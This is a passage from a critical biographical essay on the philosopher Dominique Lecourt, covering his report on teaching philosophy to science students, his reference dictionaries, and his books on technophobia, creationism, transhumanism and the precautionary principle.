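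Many scientists also thought philosophy useless to research, and Lecourt answered them with examples from the history of physics. Einstein had said that Ernst Mach's book on mechanics was essential to his work on special relativity, because Mach exposed the assumptions behind Newton's absolute space. Bohr, Heisenberg and Schrödinger went back to the classics of philosophy when quantum theory left them unsure what physics describes. Lecourt also claimed that if physicists had paid more attention to philosophy, they would not have neglected for some fifty years Henri Poincaré and Jacques Hadamard's discovery that tiny differences in a system's starting point can lead to very different outcomes. This last example is weak, since the later study of chaos depended heavily on computers. Some of the people he consulted thought the cases of Einstein and quantum theory exceptional. Lecourt replied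 that these cases only made visible what happens in science all the time, but he argued this from the most famous episodes in modern physics.

On biology, he returned to Lysenko. To the causes he had given in 1976, he added that the best French biologists of 1948 had lacked the philosophical culture to argue clearly about genetics. This is hard on Monod, who had seen at once that the real question was how Lysenko got his power. Lecourt also wrote that Lysenkoism had ruined Soviet agriculture, which had never really recovered. He had been much less harsh in his 1976 book, where he insisted that vernalization worked in dry regions.

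His other example from biology better shows what he hoped to teach. American creationists ask whether evolution is a fact or a theory. When biologists such as Stephen Jay Gould answer that it is a fact, the creationists ask who observed it. Lecourt thought biologists should refuse the choice. Evolution is a theory, but a scientific one that coordinates many facts and suggests new research. The story in Genesis gives believers values and certainty, but nobody uses it to discover anything.

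Lecourt thought medical students needed philosophy even more, and that courses in ethics were not enough. The philosophers Jean Gayon, Claude Debru and Anne Fagot-Largeault pointed out to him that much medical research now came from people who were not doctors, which reopened the question of how far medicine is a science. Complex instruments and industrial drugs were moving decisions from the individual doctor to groups. People were also going to hospitals for reasons other than illness, such as cosmetic treatment. Doctors with no training in philosophy were teaching "ethics" by passing on their own values, which Lecourt thought were often theological values in disguise.

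He found that students wanted such teaching, but that most courses depended on one or two enthusiasts. A course at Nancy had ended when the university no longer had a post for it. Elsewhere, chemists and biologists had taught themselves enough history or philosophy to give a course, and Lecourt asked what people would say of a philosopher who taught physics in his spare time. The confusion was greatest in medicine. A ministerial order of 1992 had allowed for the philosophy and history of science in the first year, but later orders replaced it with a general module in the social sciences. Where first-year courses existed, they counted towards a competitive examination with hundreds of candidates, and they usually had no seminars.

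Lecourt made these main recommendations:

- Universities should offer science students an optional module of 50 hours, half lectures and half classes, in the second, third and fourth years. Nobody should receive a *maîtrise*, the four-year degree, without passing at least one. Medical students should take a similar module in the philosophy and history of medicine.
- Students should receive the reading list and a detailed plan in advance, as in Germany and the United States. In the examination they should comment on a text, with any documents they liked beside them, because science students had little practice in writing the traditional French essay.
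- Candidates for the philosophy agrégation should first pass two modules in mathematics or a natural science. Philosophy departments depended on their success in that competition, so they would have to start teaching some science.
- The state should create lectureships for the new courses and a national institute for the philosophy of science to train teachers and check the quality of the courses.

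Some of the proposals favoured Lecourt's own institutions. He named Paris 7 among the universities that could lead the way and asked for the Association Diderot, which he chaired, to become a foundation. His larger aim was to revive the German idea of the university, in which philosophers, scientists and scholars meet to consider where knowledge is leading. Kant had sketched this idea in 1798, and Wilhelm von Humboldt put it into practice in Berlin in 1810. (Lecourt mistakenly credits Wilhelm's brother, the naturalist Alexander.) A more recent model was the course of philosophy for scientists that Althusser had given at the École normale supérieure in 1967–68, when Lecourt was a student there.

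Allègre acted on the report before he left office. According to Séré and Galiana (2002), in *Enseigner la philosophie des sciences en DEUG scientifique*, he created five posts and gave universities three years to introduce the teaching, but interest faded when a new minister arrived. Five lecturers were too few to teach a compulsory subject to every science student in France, and Lecourt had warned that a badly taught course would be worse than none.

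Séré and Galiana, who wrote as science teachers, thought laboratory classes were part of the answer. When students repeat a measurement and get different results, they have to ask what place chance has in a subject they had learned as strictly determined. Earlier research by Séré and colleagues found that students could manage the statistics but doubted that physicists had any right to use them. Science teachers could start discussions from such cases, which would have eased the shortage of philosophers but relied on the untrained goodwill that Lecourt distrusted.

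The journalist Dominique Leglu, in a tribute after Lecourt's death, *Les scientifiques doivent s'interroger sur les concepts qu'ils mettent en œuvre* (Sciences et Avenir, 2022), remembered him insisting, courteously but firmly, that philosophy was not a "cultural ornament". He had consulted her for the report in 1999, when she was a science editor at the newspaper *Libération*.

### Paris 7 and the Centre Georges Canguilhem

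Paris 7 had no philosophy department, so its philosophers held posts in other departments. Most students on its research course in the history and philosophy of science had a scientific training. Lecourt helped found a department for the subject. He also supported the psychoanalyst Pierre Fédida in creating the Centre d'études du vivant, where philosophers, biologists, lawyers, doctors and psychoanalysts studied the social questions that biology and medicine raise. In 1999 Lecourt complained that the university still classed this centre as a mere shared service, probably because it cut across the disciplines.

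He later founded the Centre Georges Canguilhem, which he named after his old teacher. He does not mention the centre when describing the university's work in the 1999 report, so it probably dates from the following decade. He had argued in the report that only active research in the philosophy of science and medicine could sustain the teaching, and the centre gave the university a base for both. According to the Lycée Buffon, he directed it until January 2012, though others say he left in 2011. The centre is now part of SPHERE, a larger research unit for the history and philosophy of science.

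From 2003 to 2007 Lecourt chaired the philosophy section of the Conseil national des universités, the body that decides who may apply for French university posts. He also directed a doctoral school for the philosophy, history and teaching of the sciences from 2001 to 2008.

### The dictionaries and the Presses universitaires de France

The *Dictionnaire d'histoire et philosophie des sciences* (1999) applies the thesis of Lecourt's first book to a reference work. He and his contributors assumed that the best way to understand a scientific concept is often to follow how scientists formed it. More than 160 authors, most of them French, wrote nearly 450 entries. Concepts and themes have full articles, while about 150 individuals have only short notices. Seven entries cover institutions such as the Royal Society and the Institut Pasteur.

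Jean-François Stoffel, who reviewed it in a Belgian journal as *Dictionnaire d'histoire et philosophie des sciences*, welcomed it because nothing like it existed in French. He thought the articles by specialists excellent and the rest uneven. One of his examples is the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. If a result contradicts a prediction, the theory may be false, the instrument may be faulty, or an assumption about how the instrument works may be mistaken, and the result does not show which. The thesis has no entry. The article on the physicist Pierre Duhem mentions it without explaining that it concerns whole groups of hypotheses, and readers must look under "expérience" for a proper account.

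Stoffel also found that some authors were so keen to trace the history of a concept that they forgot to define it. This is a natural risk of Lecourt's principle, and readers cannot follow how a word's meaning changed if they don't know what it means. Several bibliographies were also out of date, including the one on Alexandre Koyré, a leading French historian of science. The book sold well enough to reach an enlarged fourth edition of almost 1,200 pages in 2006. In 2000 Lecourt received the Gegner prize of the Académie des sciences morales et politiques, perhaps for the dictionary, although he had published other work in the same period.

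The *Dictionnaire de la pensée médicale* (2004) followed the same plan, with 180 authors and nearly 300 entries but no biographies. Lecourt wanted to make medical thought part of general culture. Esteban Rodríguez Ocaña, a historian at Granada, called it imposing in his review, *Dictionnaire de la pensée médicale* (2006), and took it as a sign that the school of Bachelard and Canguilhem was still alive. But he found many articles dry, with too little about people, and he could not see why a medical dictionary had several entries on electricity and none on the body or on colonial medicine.

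The Presses universitaires de France (PUF) published both books. Lecourt chaired its supervisory board from 2001 to 2014. He and Étienne Balibar, another former pupil of Althusser, edited its series "Pratiques théoriques" for more than twenty years. From 2011 he also ran Libris, PUF's main shareholder until the reinsurance group Scor bought the publisher in 2014.

### *Les Piètres penseurs*

In 1999 Lecourt also published a pamphlet against the philosophers known in France from television and the press. Its title, *Les Piètres penseurs* ("sorry thinkers"), plays on *maîtres penseurs* ("master thinkers"). The English translation, *The Mediocracy: French Philosophy Since the Mid-1970s*, appeared in 2001. The "new philosophers", several of them former Maoists, had become famous in the mid-1970s for denouncing Marxism. In Droit's summary, Lecourt argued that the media philosophers were poor thinkers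 compared with their elders.

The report to Allègre, from the same year, shows more clearly what he expected of a philosopher. He wrote that philosophy cannot consist of rules for a wise life, or it becomes a secular substitute for religion. He argued that great philosophers, from Plato to Wittgenstein, had disturbed people more than they soothed them, and had done so by learning from changes in the sciences. He admitted that Kierkegaard, Nietzsche and Heidegger had built their thought against this view, but answered that they too were reacting to science. This answer is a little too easy, because it means no philosopher could be a counterexample.

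Lecourt did not object to the media as such. He wrote columns for the newspaper *La Croix* and the magazine *La Recherche*, and in 2006 the television channel France 5 broadcast his documentaries on the brain, the gene and maps.

### The tribute of 2024

On 1 February 2024 Université Paris Cité, the successor of Paris 7, held a conference in Lecourt's memory. Chevènement opened it, forty years after he had asked for the Collège international de philosophie, and Balibar spoke on Lecourt's rationalism. The surgeon Alain-Charles Masquelet called his talk "maître de parole, maître de pensée" (a master of speech and of thought). In the programme, *Colloque en hommage à Dominique Lecourt*, the organisers credited Lecourt with a central part in establishing the history and philosophy of science in France and abroad between the 1970s and the 1990s. Both organisers worked at the centre he had founded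 and were writing a tribute, so they were unlikely to criticise him. They also called him an admired teacher, mentioning in particular the physics students he had taught for many years, who had not come to university to study philosophy.

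## How he came to write on technology and ethics, 1990–2022

In 1990 Lecourt published *Contre la peur* ("Against Fear"), the first of five books on why people distrust the science they depend on. In the Lysenko affair he had studied a state that justified its policies with a supposed science. He now found milder forms of this habit in democracies, and he thought the enemies of science shared it.

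### Two answers to one fear

Lecourt's main target in *Contre la peur* is scientism. He gave the word a political meaning, as Matej Ažman points out in a Slovenian review of the book, whereas many people use it for the belief that science can explain everything. For Lecourt, scientism is the belief that the natural sciences can show people how to order society and can guarantee its progress, so that science justifies the policy it serves. He called this "Chancellor Bacon's dream", after the English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon, and traced it through Hobbes, Condorcet and Comte to Marx, whom he was by then willing to place in a tradition he was attacking.

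He thought few people still held the dream in its classical form. Managers and administrators had replaced it with "technologism", a faith in efficiency that has no moral aims and cannot rouse citizens. But he still found the dream in economics, where experts treat political events as the effects of laws that only they understand. He also found it in people who expect science to bring certain ruin, because they too believe that science decides what becomes of society.

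Lecourt answered both groups with an account of science as daring thought. He argued that the discovery of Neptune, which textbooks often cite as proof that science consists of rational prediction, depended on a bold speculation. Astronomers calculated the planet's position from Newton's theory, and nobody can perceive gravitation or absolute space. He also denied that there is one scientific method, because scientists change their methods when a new theory gives them new objects to study. He agreed with the mathematician René Thom that researchers who only pile up measurements within existing theories make no real progress.

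He held that thinking of this kind, without dogma or guarantees, arouses a *sourde peur*, a dull, hidden fear, and that scientism and hostility to science are two ways of calming it. Ažman objects that Lecourt put the fear in his title but says almost nothing more about it. People have openly felt both hope and horror at science from the beginning, so it is unclear why he calls the fear hidden. The objection is serious because Lecourt's comparison of the two camps depends on both having the same fear, and four years after the Chernobyl accident, many people could say exactly what they were afraid of.

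In 1992 a large group of scientists, including about fifty Nobel laureates, signed the Heidelberg Appeal, which denounced the opponents of scientific and industrial progress as irrational. Lecourt did not simply take their side. The 1993 edition of his *Contre la peur* added an essay called "La critique de l'Appel de Heidelberg", according to Open Library's record of the book.

### Creationism and the scientists who helped it

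*L'Amérique entre la Bible et Darwin* (1992) is about the American campaigns against the teaching of evolution. Lecourt updated its argument in a lecture at the Collège de France, *Le créationnisme scientifique américain* (2005). He begins with the Scopes trial of 1925, in which a Tennessee court fined a young teacher for teaching evolution, but progressive Americans thought they had won the argument.

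By 1981, when an Arkansas law came to trial in Little Rock, the creationists had changed their tactics. They no longer tried to ban evolution, and instead demanded "balanced treatment" for "creation science", a doctrine that Protestant fundamentalists had worked out in the 1960s. Its textbooks imitate academic research in order to show that the earth is about six thousand years old and that the Flood really happened. The Arkansas law restricted lessons to "scientific" evidence, as a way round the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. Judge William Overton saw through this and struck the law down in January 1982. The Supreme Court ended the last law of the kind in 1987. (Lecourt says that the vote was very close, but it was seven to two.)

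The next doctrine, intelligent design, appeared in the early 1990s. Its supporters accept most of modern biology but argue that living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer. Lecourt replied that the clergyman William Paley had made this argument in 1802, comparing organisms to a watch. Darwin studied Paley's book and developed a new concept of adaptation to escape its argument. Lecourt had made much the same objection to Lysenko, who also brought purposes back into nature. Lecourt also said that intelligent design suggests no new research, since its supporters can only reinterpret what others have found.

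He gave several reasons why this happened in the United States. Since the late eighteenth century, American evangelists had treated the Bible as a collection of facts to study by induction, the method Bacon had recommended for studying nature. Elected school boards choose the curriculum and the textbooks, so publishers avoided the subject of evolution. He also thought many Americans revere the Constitution because they see an unwritten, biblical one behind it. Clarence Darrow, who defended Scopes, had objected to the court opening its hearing with a reading from Scripture.

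Lecourt also blamed some biologists. The creationists of the 1980s presented their campaign as a reply to E. O. Wilson, who had extended his sociobiology to human beings, and to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). They called such views brutal and contrary to Christian charity. Lecourt thought these biologists' dogmatism gave the fundamentalists an alibi. The word fits, because by his own dates creation science is older than either Wilson's book or Dawkins's, so the biologists did not cause the campaign, though they may have made it more persuasive.

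### Myths and ethics committees

In *Prométhée, Faust, Frankenstein* (1996), an illustrated book of 87 pages, Lecourt turned to the stories behind the fear of science. Prometheus steals fire from the gods, Faust sells his soul, and Frankenstein makes a living creature and abandons it. Its subtitle refers to the "imaginary foundations of ethics". Leglu recalled in Sciences et Avenir that Lecourt reworked these myths while continuing to defend the progress of knowledge. In 2011, he complained that Hollywood had made the biologist or doctor into a murderer obsessed with absolute power.

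Meanwhile he had begun to deal with ethics in practice, sitting on the life-science ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, from 1993 to 1998. He chaired the ethics committee of the Institut de recherche pour le développement (IRD), the French agency for research in the tropics and the Mediterranean, from 2002 (Mantell, 2002) until 2009.

This committee had nine members, two of them from developing or emerging countries. It reviewed research plans, mostly medical ones, and answered staff questions on matters such as conflicts of interest and database ownership. In its first term it also drew up sixteen principles, which it later updated in the IRD's *Guide des bonnes pratiques de la recherche pour le développement* (2012). The principles follow the order of a research project, from the first plan to the use of the results, and are meant to make the partnership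 with poorer countries fair.

The guide separates professional rules from ethics. Partners can write rules into a contract and settle most disputes by applying them. But sometimes they disagree about the values behind the rules. This might happen if researchers wanted each patient's consent where families expected to decide together. No existing text settles such a conflict, so independent committees on both sides have to discuss it. The guide is a collective work, but this distinction fits Lecourt's 1999 complaint that doctors were teaching their own values as "ethics".

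### *Humain, posthumain*

Lecourt's main book on technology, *Humain, posthumain* (2003), concerns biotechnology and transhumanism. Transhumanists want to use every available technology to change human beings, by strengthening their abilities and removing disability, ageing and perhaps death. People changed this way might no longer count as human, hence the word "posthuman". Rey (2019), in *L'avenir du transhumanisme*, cites research that traces the term "transhumanism" to the French engineer Jean Coutrot in the late 1930s. The World Transhumanist Association dates only from 1998, and Lecourt recalled in the 2011 edition that hardly anyone outside the United States knew of the movement when he wrote the book.

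Lecourt divides the debate into two camps. The bio-catastrophists believe that cloning and genetically modified crops are leading humanity to ruin, and some speak of crimes against the human species. The techno-prophets welcome the end of humanity as we know it, because they expect the mind to free itself from the body. In *La version française de l'imaginaire posthumain*, Lambert (2009) names the American inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec among the prophets. The bio-catastrophist camp is European, and its main figures are the German philosophers Hans Jonas and Jürgen Habermas.

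Lecourt's central claim is that both camps think in a theological pattern, giving technology the role that Christians gave to God's plan, with salvation or damnation at the end of history. The comparison fits the techno-prophets well, but a forecast may resemble a religious story and still be correct, so it is less clear what follows from the resemblance. *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme* (Hottois, 2013) describes the transhumanists' view of evolution as materialist, which makes a theological source less obvious, though materialists can also tell stories of salvation.

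Lambert doubts that views on the posthuman divide along national lines. Peter Sloterdijk, a German, caused a scandal in 1999 by taking the posthuman seriously. Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, two leading transhumanists, are Swedish and British. The French novelist Maurice Dantec wrote about posthuman mutants while attacking posthuman ideology, and he dismissed both Californian optimism and French pessimism as worthless.

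The philosophical part of the book rests on two theses. The first is that there is no fixed human nature, though some social contract theorists imagined one. The second is that technique belongs to life. "No, technique is not foreign to human life," Lecourt writes. Here he follows Canguilhem, who held that a living being sets norms for its dealings with its surroundings rather than merely submitting to them. Human beings do this partly through tools, drugs and medical devices, which also help to make each person an individual. It follows that biotechnology cannot violate human nature, but it does change the conditions in which people live, and they have to invent new norms to suit.

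He drew practical conclusions that few French philosophers would have accepted. According to Fridrichová's Czech review of the 2011 edition of *Humain, posthumain*, he saw nothing immoral in cloning the sterile partner of a couple who could not otherwise reproduce, and he accepted eugenics up to a point because it could rid people of imperfections such as aggression. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with his premise that human nature sets no standard, because someone must then decide that aggression is an imperfection, and that person is choosing for people who do not yet exist. Habermas had made a similar objection in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He feared that people whose parents had chosen their genes might no longer see their lives as their own. Denying that human nature is fixed is not enough to answer him.

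The book ends with an appendix on Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people and injured many others with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. He sent several of the bombs to scientists and computer specialists. Lecourt places Kaczynski between the two camps, as a man who tried to build a whole philosophy against science to protect life from technology. Lecourt was dismayed that Kaczynski still had admirers in Europe, and he wanted the new edition to show the violent political consequences of radical technophobia. Kaczynski is poor evidence that radical technophobia leads to violence, because far more people who feared technology turned to the law.

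Fridrichová likes the book's clear style but wants more argument. She objects that Lecourt repeatedly calls on people to change their values without explaining how. His stated ethical aim is to organise our emotions and ideas so that our own powers of thinking, acting and feeling grow along with those of others, but this gives little help to a legislator who has to decide whether to allow cloning. Fridrichová adds in his defence that giving such guidance may not be a philosopher's job.

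### The precautionary principle

In 2005 France wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution. The Observatoire du principe de précaution, made up mostly of academics, began work in May 2006 to clarify the idea and keep it from becoming a "principle of indecision". The philosopher François Ewald was its president, according to a French Senate report, and Lecourt was vice-president from 2007 to 2012.

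In a paper for the Observatoire, *L'étrange fortune du principe de précaution* (2007), Lecourt described how the meaning of the precautionary principle had expanded. The French law of 1995 applied the principle only to the environment. Under that law, scientific uncertainty must not delay effective and proportionate measures, at an acceptable cost, against serious and irreversible damage. In 1998 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, went much further and wrote that a decision-maker must prove the absence of risk. A government report of 1999 extended the principle to anyone able to start or stop an activity that might endanger others.

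Lecourt found the 1998 definition extreme, and he was right, since nobody can prove that a risk does not exist. His example was the campaign against mobile phone masts. In 2005 eight members of parliament proposed a strict limit on electromagnetic fields, although the French health agency had found no proof of harm. Lecourt said the limit would have ended FM radio and television.

He still thought the principle had exposed a real mistake in the modern idea of progress. Auguste Comte had taught that science gives foresight and foresight gives action, as if predicting an event and providing for it were the same thing. But officials dealing with environmental problems often have to act before anyone can predict the outcome. Like Bachelard, Lecourt concluded that science had never consisted of certainties.

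This also led him to treat the principle as a rule only for politicians who take uncertain decisions on behalf of the public, not as a moral rule for everyone, as Jonas's principle of responsibility was. He had some sympathy for the wish to take such decisions back from the financial markets, but he suspected that officials also used the principle to avoid blame. During the mad cow crisis, solemn talk of scientific uncertainty had drawn attention away from ordinary fraud by food companies. He said he would gladly support the principle if it led to more research, but he rejected it where it meant only abstaining, postponing and stopping.

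Pour la Solidarité's *Le principe de précaution* (2014) groups Lecourt with Ewald among those who say that the principle harms research and individual initiative, and so leaves out the half that he accepted. The lawyer Michel Prieur was harsher about the critics in general, writing in *Le principe de précaution* that they fear any obstacle to unlimited progress and profit, and that the principle is only old popular wisdom about uncertainty. Lecourt had already disputed this last point, arguing that traditional prudence helps a person choose well, whereas precaution deals with dangers that may not exist. But the 1995 text supports Prieur's side better than Lecourt allowed, because it calls for measures in proportion to the danger and does not require anyone to stop work.

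### The Institut Diderot and the case against Jonas

Almeida places *L'Âge de la peur* ("The Age of Fear", 2009) and *Contre la peur* among Lecourt's studies of technophobia and of how people relate to the future. Early in 2009, after the financial crash, Lecourt noted in *La Recherche* that political leaders were borrowing "crisis" from medicine, "regulation" from physiology and "confidence" from morals. He asked whether they were nostalgic for a natural order in society.

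In October 2009 he became director general of the Institut Diderot, a think tank that the mutual insurance group Covéa had founded to study the future of large social questions. According to Sciences et Avenir, he created it with Jean-Claude Seys. The institute invites scholars and researchers to speak and publishes their talks as short booklets, often with the debate that followed. Lecourt wrote many of the forewords, on subjects from fanaticism to the future of food. He had formed his views well before he worked for an insurer, a business with an obvious interest in how society treats uncertain risks. He was still director in 2019. The philosopher André Comte-Sponville, with whom he had produced a booklet on political correctness, later succeeded him.

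In May 2011, two months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Lecourt stated his position for a wider public in the Protestant weekly *Réforme*. His article, *Le catastrophisme ambiant nous empêche de préparer l'avenir* (2011), begins with the Christian idea that time moves towards an end. The Enlightenment had turned this into a belief in progress, which lasted until after Hiroshima. Lecourt argues that catastrophists keep the same belief in the total power of science but expect harm from it instead of good. In his view, this still flatters human beings by putting them in the place of the Devil instead of God.

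He blamed this mood partly on Jonas, who in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) had argued that humanity could now make the earth uninhabitable and must act so that genuinely human life can continue. Lecourt feared that an "ethics of fear" would produce a new type of person, *l'homme précautionneux* (the cautious man), who gives up progress because he demands certainties that nobody can have. He preferred the approach of Gaston Berger, the founder of *la prospective*, the French study of the future. Berger taught that people can prepare for what they cannot foresee, to avert dangers and seize opportunities.

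This is partly unfair to Jonas. In 2007 Lecourt had correctly called Jonas's method a "heuristic of fear", in which people discover what they want to protect by imagining its loss. They may then act more energetically. *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe* (Gillouard, 2020) examines how catastrophist thinkers, from Jonas to Jean-Pierre Dupuy, can move people to keep the earth habitable. Jonas and Lecourt differ most over mistakes that nobody can undo. Lecourt's model of knowledge is a science that advances by correcting its errors. That model works well as long as someone survives to correct them, but Jonas was writing about cases where nobody might survive.

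### The foreword of 2019

Lecourt wrote about transhumanism again in 2019, in a very different tone, in a short foreword to Rey's lecture at the Institut Diderot. He warns of "peril" to the definition of a human being and says the human condition seems to be becoming obsolete. He asks whether our children will live in a world run by artificial intelligence and a few masters with implants, while the poor struggle to meet their basic needs. He writes that some people are already working on our "replacement" by conscious machines, and that this is not science fiction.

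In 2003 Lecourt would probably have called a writer of such sentences a bio-catastrophist. The foreword expresses even more alarm than the lecture it introduces. Rey thought the most spectacular promises, such as immortality and uploading the mind to a computer, were not serious, and that large companies supported them because they helped their current business.

Yet much of the foreword is consistent with the earlier books. Lecourt calls the doctrine behind transhumanism an absolute "scientism", which he had opposed since 1990. Most of his fears concern power and inequality, and he had already written in *Réforme* of a world divided between people whom multinationals manipulate through their emotions and others devoted to performance. He also repeats that ethics cannot consist only of prohibitions and should explore "new ways of being", which is close to the conclusion of *Humain, posthumain*.

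He had therefore changed his mind about the danger more than about the principles. In 2003 he saw the techno-prophets mainly as people with a strange belief, and by 2019 he saw powerful American companies behind them. But his warning about the definition of a human being is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that there is no fixed human nature, because if that is true, people have always been free to revise the definition. Lecourt could have replied that he was defending the humanism of the Enlightenment, which people had made and could lose, but the foreword is too short for him to work this out.
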